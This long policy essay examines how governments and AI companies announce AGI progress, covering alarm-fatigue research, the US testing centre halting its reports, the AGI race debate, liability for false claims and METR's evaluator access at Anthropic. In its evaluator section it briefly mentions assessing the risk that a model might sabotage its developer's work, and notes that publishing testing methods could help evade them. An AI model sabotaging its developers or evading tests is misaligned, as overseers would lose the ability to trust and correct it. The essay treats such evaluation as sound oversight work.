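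Later that month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", meaning without new rules. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, writes that this set him apart even from the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. At the end of September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" and announced that they had signed a voluntary safety agreement.

A government can talk up AI's economic potential and play down its dangers without contradicting itself. An official could honestly believe that AI will transform the economy, that the danger is manageable and that the worst outcome would be for China to develop the technology first. These beliefs are also convenient, since the large benefits justify public support for the industry and the manageable danger justifies not regulating it.

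The administration also has rival camps, which Curi (2026) describes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that a slowdown or new rules would hurt competition. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the new task force and a former Silicon Valley investor, told Curi that fixed rules could soon be out of date, and that everyone agreed "we need to win". Some of Washington's seemingly contradictory statements may simply come from different camps.

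### The testing centre goes quiet

The US Commerce Department has a small body that checks what AI models can do. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In the autumn of 2025 it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the result as proof that American AI dominates.

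In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

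The centre's independence was weakening at the same time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Lutnick had also invited two White House officials to help run the centre, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office wrote the letter refusing the documents. In November two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

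Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked for more funding for it.

Officials have a legitimate reason to keep some results private. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer systems would interest criminals and foreign intelligence services, and Hsiao links the June order to a wider push on national security. But the centre could have published a general finding, such as whether a model was more dangerous than its predecessor, without explaining how to misuse the model. The security case for withholding the testing framework is weaker still, because it describes how officials test models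 rather than what they found, although publishing it might help someone evade the tests.

Outsiders can be fairly sure that the government has results to publish, because Curi reports that officials had already used the voluntary reviews on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that publishes nothing, by contrast, may never have run the test. But outsiders can't tell what the unpublished results show. The models might be more dangerous than the president implies or less impressive than he boasts, and the White House would have a reason to withhold either finding.

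The change also removed one of the few ways to check official claims. While the centre was publishing its results, readers could compare Trump's "by a lot" with the government's own measurements. Now the public has only the president's claims and the companies' scores. The one comparison the centre is known for put American models ahead, and the government readily publicised it.

### What China and Britain say

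Xi Jinping gave his fullest recent account of AI in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet and said intelligent technologies were "unleashing enormous power". Although he talked the technology up, he never mentioned AGI, superintelligence or a race in the complete Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi, 2026). He talked about using AI in every industry, a policy China calls "AI+", and said the core industries of the intelligent economy were already worth more than a trillion yuan.

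Xi also took the danger more seriously than Trump did. He asked for early-warning and emergency systems, said AI must always remain under human control, and argued that the faster AI advances, the sooner governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He also asked countries not to overstretch the idea of national security in AI, according to *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. He didn't name a target, but the obvious target is the American restrictions on selling chips to China.

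Each part of the speech suits Chinese interests. China is short of advanced chips, so it does better competing on applications than on the largest models. Developing countries, to which Xi offered 5,000 training places, care more about weather warnings than about superintelligence. And if Slantchev's argument applies, a government that was racing would have good reason to sound as though it wasn't, because an alarmed United States might tighten its chip controls.

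However, Chinese policy matches the speech. In August 2025 the government set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Local officials have to answer for targets like these, so the government probably didn't set them just as a distraction. The simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders care most about applications, though they could also be funding something more ambitious.

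Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further than either on the pace of progress. In a speech on 30 November 2026, which his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He asked other countries to agree that humans must always stay in control, and promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on oversight and disclosure.

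Burnham had grounds for this. METR had published its findings on Anthropic's acceleration less than four weeks before, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models itself. He also had less to lose than Trump, because the largest frontier developers are American and most of the burden of slowing down would fall outside Britain. A British prime minister who brings the great powers together also gains prestige. He was cautious about his next step, indicating that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. A government that thought the tipping point was months away might hurry to legislate, but it might also reason that a British law alone would do little about models built in California.

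### Is there a race?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, argues that China isn't racing to AGI, which would mean American officials have been overstating a threat. It concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying that promotes this story. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a submission that also argued against restrictive rules.

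Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China doesn't publicly talk or act as if it is determined to reach superintelligence first. Washington's conduct is inconsistent with its language, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force in 1960 would be an example of such a group. They add that some of the people who talk about a race probably believe in it.

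People who think the race is real can point to Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, set out a path to artificial superintelligence and promised to spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) the company had already committed over three years. They can also point to Xi, who in April 2025 told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, to mobilise the whole nation's resources to make China self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington, argued that China could catch up quickly by stealing American methods and building power stations faster, whatever its leaders were saying at the time.

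Spending offers some evidence that China was not making an all-out effort. Alibaba's commitment came to about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. But these figures are over a year old, and low spending could mean either that China doesn't want to race or that it can't buy the chips. People who believe China is racing can also argue that a secret programme wouldn't appear in Alibaba's accounts.

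Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing in 2025, define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive one's decisions about AI, and they don't think the United States or China was doing this at the time. Competition for markets, chips and prestige is different, and nobody seriously doubts that it exists. American officials often conflate the two, citing Chinese factories and exports as evidence of a contest that only one side can win.

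Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger case about the Chinese state's *declared* aims, and the American claims went further than the evidence published to support them. Intelligence agencies may hold evidence that supports them. But the claims could help cause the race they describe. A Chinese leader who hears Trump say "whoever wins AI wins" has good reason to put the chance of an American race well above 20 percent, and in the example with payoffs of 3 and 2.5, China should then race too.

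### What officials believe

Archives sometimes show, years later, what officials believed when they spoke. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the damage from bad mortgages "seems likely to be contained". Transcripts of the Federal Reserve's 2007 meetings, released in 2013, showed that its leaders had badly underestimated the danger in private too, which suggests that he was mistaken rather than trying to calm the markets. Khrushchev, by contrast, was bluffing, since his own engineers knew that the missiles didn't exist.

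No such record is available for AI. Many officials probably play down superintelligence because they don't believe in it, rather than because they know something alarming. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Sacks and Krishnan, who both came from the technology industry, had at least thought about the question. Most of their colleagues may make reassuring statements without having formed any private estimate.

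Outsiders can learn a little more from what officials do out of public view. While Trump was insisting that AI needed no guardrails beyond himself, Bessent and Wiles were encouraging reviews of the most powerful models before the public could judge them. Some people close to the president evidently took the danger more seriously than he appeared to. This doesn't show that he privately agreed with them. He may not have followed the details, or may have tolerated the reviews because they were voluntary and placed little burden on the companies.

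The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to finish its work, until about the start of February 2027. Its members include the head of American intelligence, who can see both the testing centre's findings and spies' reports about China. If they recommend binding rules, they will contradict the president's public position and do themselves some harm, so outsiders could reasonably infer that the private evidence was worrying. A recommendation to carry on as before would be much harder to interpret, because officials would make it if the evidence was reassuring, if they hadn't looked closely, or if they knew what the president wanted to hear.

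## What repeated premature announcements do to audiences

When a company or government announces a breakthrough too early, people who remember the mistake will probably trust that source less next time, which is reasonable. Some may stop paying attention to the subject altogether, so that good evidence from other sources no longer changes their minds. This is true alarm fatigue, and it is more dangerous because people could miss the real event even when a reliable source reports it. The two reactions look alike from the outside, since people dismiss the announcement in both cases.

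### How much to discount an unreliable speaker

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive this year, and that a company would announce it in 90 percent of the years in which it arrived. How much an announcement should raise the listener's estimate then depends on how often the company makes one in ordinary years, when transformative AI does not arrive. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 imaginary years, in which transformative AI arrives in 100 and the other 900 are ordinary.

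| | Careful company (announces in 10% of ordinary years) | Careless company (announces in 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements in real years | 90 | 90 |
| Announcements in ordinary years | 90 | 540 |
| Chance that the year is real, after an announcement | 50% | 14% |
| Chance that the year is real, after silence | 1% | 3% |

A listener who raises their estimate from 10 percent to only 14 percent after the careless company's announcement is not tired or cynical. An increase that small may not change what the listener does. A precaution that costs $1,000 and prevents a $5,000 loss is worth taking only when the chance of the loss is above 20 percent, so the listener should take it after the careful company's announcement but not after the careless one's.

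Listeners usually have to work out whether a company is careless or careful. Suppose they think the two equally likely, then hear an announcement in a year that turns out to be ordinary. A careless company is six times as likely as a careful one to make such an announcement, so the chance that the company is careless rises from 50 to 86 percent. Two ordinary years without an announcement would bring that chance most of the way back to 50 percent. But people notice announcements more than silence, so they may judge a company more harshly than its full record deserves.

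Now suppose an independent evaluator publishes a test result that is eight times as likely in a real year as in an ordinary one. A listener who was at 14 percent after the careless company's announcement should move to 57 percent. A listener with alarm fatigue ignores the result and stays at 14. Discounting the company made almost no difference to the listener's estimate, but ignoring the evaluator leaves it 43 points too low.

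Treating a whole industry as one speaker is a milder version of the same error. Suppose five careful companies each make a mistaken announcement in 10 percent of ordinary years, independently of one another. At least one of them will do so in 41 percent of those years. Someone who only notices that "AI people" are saying it again will put the chance that they are right at about 21 percent, while an announcement from one named company, judged on its own record, would justify 50 percent.

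### Evidence from shocks, storms and sirens

Emergency managers have worried for decades that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, this worry led the National Weather Service to urge residents who thought the storm was overhyped to err on the side of caution, as Mackie (2023) recounts in *False Alarms and Near Misses*. Studies of whether false alarms have this effect have produced conflicting results.

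In laboratory experiments reported in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it and later threatened them again. The cancellation made them less afraid the second time. In one version, volunteers received three successive warnings before the shock and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted straight after the first warning. This suggests that people decide early, so a false alarm that dulls their first reaction could matter a good deal. But the volunteers' weaker fear could be justified, since the experimenter had already misled them once.

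Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured the discount more directly. He gave 138 students a task while alarms went off, and varied whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. Matching is inefficient, because if ignoring a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, someone who answers 75 percent of alarms that are true 75 percent of the time will be right in 62.5 percent of cases, while someone who answers all of them will be right in 75 percent. People can also discount too little. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment.

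*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other differences between them. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. However, the study didn't observe how people responded to warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways it didn't account for.

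Ten years later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and matched the answers to each county's warning record. On average, about 87 percent of the warnings in a respondent's county had been false. This figure did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. One reason may be that hardly anyone knew it. Respondents guessed 39 percent on average, and their guesses were unrelated to the true figure.

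The surveys have weaknesses too. They relied on what people said they had done, and most respondents lived with very high false-alarm rates, so it is hard to tell what a low rate would do. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier national survey of 804 people, by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in which people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Deaths are harder to misreport than behaviour, so the surveys don't refute the finding about casualties, but they make it less certain that the cause was people ignoring warnings after false alarms.

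In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for Hurricane Bertha and, within two months, for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents less than two weeks after Fran and found that 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran (Dow 1998, *Crying Wolf*). The increase doesn't prove that false alarms are harmless, because Fran was the stronger storm. But only a few of those who said they would stay next time gave the earlier misses as a reason, and most of them hadn't left for either storm.

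The residents had a low opinion of official advice. When asked what a future decision would depend on, fewer than 2 percent of them mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. They relied instead on the media, especially the Weather Channel, and on their own judgement of the storm's strength and path. This is nearly the opposite of alarm fatigue, since people who doubted the officials looked for better evidence.

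**Experiments with money at stake.** Researchers can avoid the differences between places by randomly assigning people to different rates of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. The study had 354 students, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. False alarms made up 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt (64 percent) in one condition and 38 of 56 (68 percent) in another. Students who received the extra false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less and earned less, though the effect was moderate.

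Those students discounted the recommendations more than they should have. Even in the worse condition, 18 of the 56 recommendations came before a real freeze, so following one saved about $1,600 on average and cost $1,000. This was not alarm fatigue in the full sense, though, because the students were doubting the source that had misled them. The effect also depends on how much the false-alarm rate changes. LeClerc and Joslyn report that lowering it slightly made no significant difference, while very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions.

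*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) came closer to separating the discount from fatigue. People in Britain played ten rounds, each representing a season, and said how much of a 500-point budget they would spend on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine rounds, some saw accurate forecasts, in which about 28 percent of warnings were false, while others saw exaggerated forecasts, in which about 57 percent were false. In the tenth round, everyone saw accurate forecasts.

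People who had seen the exaggerated forecasts paid less for protection after a warning, which is a cry-wolf effect. But this effect was small compared with that of the probability in the forecast. They trusted the source less but still paid more when it stated a higher probability.

Studies of collision warnings for drivers conflict in much the same way. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less responsive and others in which they made little difference. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system watched the road themselves and coped better when it missed a hazard.

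Most of this research concerns dangers that come and go within hours or days. In *Warning Fatigue* (2013), Mackie argued that people respond differently to a danger they hear about for months, and studied Australians in bushfire-prone areas during the 2011–12 fire season. Authorities there warn about fire every year, but major disasters come only once every ten or twenty years. Mackie's results suggested that media talk about fire during the winter had tired people of the message before the official warnings began. If so, talk from one source weakened the response to warnings from another, which would fit the strict meaning of alarm fatigue. The evidence is tentative because Mackie inferred this from changes in survey answers rather than from an experiment.

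The town of Carnation, in Washington state, lies below a dam whose sirens have repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but a dam failure might not leave her time to do that.

False alarms seem to make people respond less, usually by a small or moderate amount. Most people who stop trusting one source keep using others. Announcements about AI are more like the bushfire warnings than the tornado warnings, because the public hears them constantly, from many sources, for years before anything decisive happens. This makes Mackie's finding the most relevant, though it is also among the least certain.

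### Announcements of AGI from 1965 to early 2026

People have been announcing human-level AI, or promising it soon, for about sixty years. The table lists five of the best-known cases before September 2026, when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived.

| Announcement | Definition or standard | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: within twenty years | Machines can do any work a person can do | Clearly wrong by 1985 |
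| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, October 2023: already here | Broad ability, including at tasks nobody trained the model for | No retreat, and no agreement |
| Enthusiasts for OpenAI's o3, from December 2024: this is AGI | High benchmark scores, or the impression it made | Lower scores for the released model, then rapid progress |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: we know how to build it | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | Two weeks later, he denied that OpenAI had built it |
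| Jensen Huang, March 2026: achieved | AI that can create a billion-dollar company | He repeated the claim in September without the definition |

Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made the clearest of these claims. He wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The prediction had a specific deadline and standard, and it was wrong by a wide margin. Simon was a university professor with no AI company to promote, so it was probably an honest mistake.

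Governments did lose patience with the field. Britain cut most of its university AI research after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and American defence funding also fell in the 1970s, partly because Congress wanted military research to have clearer military uses. But funders were evidently willing to listen to new promises again by 1983, two years before Simon's deadline, when DARPA began its costly and premature push for what we would now call AGI.

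In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said they expected people to look back on the language models of 2023, with all their faults, as the first real examples of AGI. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that many people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and awkward, and later computers improved on it but were still the same kind of machine. Later events could not easily refute the claim, because they had already conceded the models' faults. Sceptics who called it a false alarm and supporters who called it correct could both keep their views as the models improved.

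The excitement about o3 began on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI reported that the model had scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent with much more computing power. GPT-4o had scored about 5 percent. Neither OpenAI nor François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, said that o3 was AGI, and Chollet pointed out that it still failed some very easy puzzles. But when OpenAI released o3 the following April, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he seriously thought it was AGI, and asked doubters how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

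By then o3's other headline result, about 25 percent on the FrontierMath test, looked somewhat less impressive. OpenAI had paid for the test and could see much of its data. A comment under a January 2025 post by Marcus quotes Epoch AI, which built the test, as saying that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this. The released model scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. The two figures weren't strictly comparable, because the released model was a different version and Epoch used a newer set of problems. Still, someone who had believed the December figure had good reason to feel misled.

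In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman claimed that he knew how to build AGI, not that he had built it, but excited followers quickly exaggerated the claim. Marcus describes one influencer who alleged that Altman had called an emergency meeting because AGI was "weeks not years" away. On 20 January Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and was not about to deploy it, and told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold. He was mostly correcting what other people had said, though his own essay had encouraged them, so a listener who blamed him for the whole episode would have discounted him too much.

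Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected several forecasts that other leaders made in the same weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably a handful of years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was fairly confident that within two or three years models would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Altman had reportedly told Donald Trump that the industry would deliver AGI during his new term, which ends in January 2029. Axios complained that "a few years" is a convenient forecast, close enough to be tempting but far enough off that people will have forgotten it when it falls due.

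One can test that complaint by checking whether the predicted date keeps moving. A speaker who says "three years" every year tells listeners nothing about when AGI will arrive. But anyone who dismissed the forecasts of early 2025 as false alarms did so too soon. None of them has reached its predicted date yet, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's leaders were talking as if AGI had come early. Some of the evidence Axios gave for its scepticism, such as models that couldn't count the letters in a word, was also soon out of date.

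In March 2026, Huang agreed with Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, but he narrowed the claim in the same interview. He said there was no chance of 100,000 AI agents building a company like Nvidia. The AI he had in mind could perhaps create a simple app that made a fortune and then faded. Anyone who saw only the headline would have thought he meant much more.

Of the five forecasts, only Simon's had both a standard and a deadline that has passed, so it is the only one everybody can agree was wrong. The others leave listeners feeling that they have heard it all before, which is harder to correct than a known error rate because nobody can say how often such forecasts are wrong.

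### Whether audiences for AI have become fatigued

Public opinion surveys alone can't show how repeated premature announcements affect audiences. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025, so the public as a whole had not stopped worrying. Fatigue might explain why concern didn't rise further after 2023, when models were improving quickly, but people may also have got used to chatbots or found them useful. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, not AGI.

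In survey experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it. The participants had presumably seen many such warnings before, so they had not stopped responding to them. But Hoes and Gilardi did not vary how many failed predictions people had heard, so we can't tell from their results whether hearing more of them would have weakened the response.

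None of this evidence isolates alarm fatigue. To isolate it, an experiment would have to vary the speaker's record and the source of the new evidence separately. Researchers could show one group AGI forecasts that failed, another group forecasts that came true, and a third group nothing. Half of each group would then read a new announcement by an AI company, and the other half test results from an evaluator with no stake in the company. If the failed forecasts weakened only the response to the company, people would be discounting an unreliable speaker, but if they also weakened the response to the evaluator, that would indicate alarm fatigue.

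Some real reactions resemble audience fatigue. White House advisers dismissed imminent AGI after GPT-5's disappointing release, despite recent evidence of stronger models. But they also had a policy to defend, so fatigue isn't the only explanation. Forecasters' surprise at the speed of Anthropic's progress in 2026 is even weaker evidence of fatigue, because much of what they would have needed to know was private.

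### How AGI differs from a storm

The research on warnings assumes that people eventually find out whether an alarm was false. But even for tornadoes, definitions of a false alarm differ. The weather service counts a warning as false if the tornado touches down in the wrong place or at the wrong time, and Trainor's survey found that members of the public used many others. AGI has no agreed moment of arrival, so two careful listeners can reasonably use different definitions and conclude from the same announcements that the speaker was usually right or always wrong. They will then discount the next announcement by very different amounts.

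The chance of a tornado is also about the same every spring, whereas AI keeps improving. Suppose this progress means the listener's starting estimate should now be 30 percent instead of 10. An announcement from the careless company, which still makes one in 60 percent of ordinary years, should then raise the estimate to 39 percent. A listener who still raises it only to about 14 percent, as was right before, would be far too low, even though the company is no more reliable. Precautions are worth taking above 20 percent, so an announcement now justifies them when previously it did not.

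OpenAI's false claim about the Erdős problems was a sign of careless checking, but it was a poor guide to how soon AI would do original mathematics, because AI did so within months.

An early announcement can be more useful than an accurate one. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and staff an agency. If a company announces transformative AI two years too soon and the government acts at once, the government will be ready one year after the technology arrives. If it waits for an accurate announcement when the technology arrives, it will be ready three years afterward. The same early announcement could ruin an investor who borrowed money to profit from it. Whether a false alarm is harmful depends partly on how the listener uses it.

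The form of an announcement also affects how much trust is lost when it proves wrong. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experimental study of forecasts, found that flat recommendations to act were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities, because they express a false certainty. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* makes a similar point about volcano alerts, which lose people's trust fastest when taken as yes-or-no predictions. "AGI has arrived" is a yes-or-no claim, whereas a forecast of a 20 percent chance of AGI within two years is not wrong merely because AGI doesn't arrive in that time.

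Fear of crying wolf can also do harm. Mackie found that emergency agencies worry about tiring the public, and may therefore delay a warning or play down how bad a disaster could be. An official who privately thinks that AI is advancing dangerously fast could likewise understate the danger to protect the government's credibility. The research gives little support for doing this. According to Mackie's later briefing note, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. Failing to warn of a real disaster does more lasting damage. People still criticise the failure to warn the towns below Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, where an eruption in 1985 killed more than 20,000. By contrast, the 1976 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière came to look justified in hindsight, even though no major eruption followed.

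## What makes an interested party's claim believable

A company whose earlier announcements proved premature gains little credibility by promising to be more careful, because a company that meant to go on exaggerating would promise the same. The company's next claim is easier to believe if it would lose something by lying, or if someone with no stake in the answer has seen the evidence.

### Liability for false claims

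American regulators already punish some false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against two investment advisers. Delphia had said between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' own data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had not done this, and that it kept making the claim after admitting the truth to examiners in 2021. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

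In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help. Prosecutors allege that the rate of automation was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were completing the purchases manually. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

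The threat of prison matters because fines alone are often too small to deter false claims. If a false claim brings in an extra $20 million and the founder expects a 5 percent chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $400 million to make the lie unprofitable on average.

All three cases depended on something an investigator could check, such as whether an algorithm existed. "AGI has arrived" is much safer to say, because American courts treat vague enthusiasm as puffery, which no reasonable investor would rely on. A sincere forecast is also hard to punish, even if it turns out badly wrong. Liability may therefore push a company that wants to impress people to make vague claims rather than precise ones.

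The rules are stricter for an S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the filing misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The buyers don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's sale raised $81.3 billion, so if an omission was discovered and the shares fell 30 percent below the offer price, buyers could claim up to about $24 billion. Anthropic could reduce that sum by showing that the shares had fallen for other reasons.

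This makes hiding an important fact as risky as inventing one. It also limits how far a company can hedge. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Once Anthropic had concluded that its research-acceleration threshold had been met, continuing to say "may" was a legal risk. That probably helps explain why its filing changed within eight days from "may imminently meet" the threshold to having met it.

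A company can satisfy the law by warning about everything. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic's filing lists existential risks alongside a warning that shareholders may find it hard to replace the directors. A reader can't tell from such a list which risks the company thinks likely.

The law also protects only investors, and even they have no claim if a company leaves out a danger to the public that would not affect the value of its shares. SB 53 partly fills this gap by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

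OpenAI is still private and has filed no S-1. Fraud law applies to what it tells investors, as it did to Nate, but the company can mostly stay silent without breaking that law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a company's silence breaks the SEC's general ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator inside the company can check a claim before anyone relies on it, whereas lawsuits come after the damage, and only if the facts get out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with the employee-like access that Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic argued that evaluators need to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and should hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees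 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and internal tools, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

METR's reviews from earlier in the year show why such access is useful. The weak staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report asked 16 people whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR saw the survey questions, which the public had not seen. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Even if all 16 people had chosen that answer, the true chance could still have been anywhere between 0 and 50 percent.

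Five of the 16 respondents first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards counted none of them as believing that the model met the threshold. The survey's title also named the threshold that the survey would help to rule out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but each of these choices made a low result more likely, and a reader of the public report could have spotted only some of them.

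Both of METR's reviews from that period relied on evidence that will not always be available. METR (2026) also examined Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and agreed that the risk was very low. But METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody outside the company can provide such evidence for a model that only the company uses.

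An evaluator's findings help the public only if the evaluator can publish them. METR's terms have changed several times in one year.

| Assessment | The company's power over publication | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Could veto the review or redact it | That a review was under way, and whether there were redactions |
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 | Could not veto the report, but could redact its own information or withdraw | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant; nothing about a company that withdrew |
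| Research acceleration at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Could redact any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether findings depended on them |

Anthropic's veto may have been less harmful than the right to withdraw quietly from the pilot, though it sounds worse. METR could say that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared and would have suspected bad news. Anthropic did not use its veto. In the pilot, a fifth company could have joined, disliked the early results and left without anyone outside knowing. It would have been like the developers in Dye's model that hide bad news by passing for developers with nothing to disclose.

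Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, as Boero (2026) confirms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can demand redactions only within categories fixed in advance, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into them. An independent arbitrator who could read the disputed passages would remove that weakness, but one more person would then see the secrets.

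Giving evaluators access carries a real security risk, because they are attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid access to public models. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. METR (2026) also reports that it sorts confidential information into six levels and that its researchers refer to unreleased models by codename. A developer that limits what evaluators may copy or take home may just be worried about theft.

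### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

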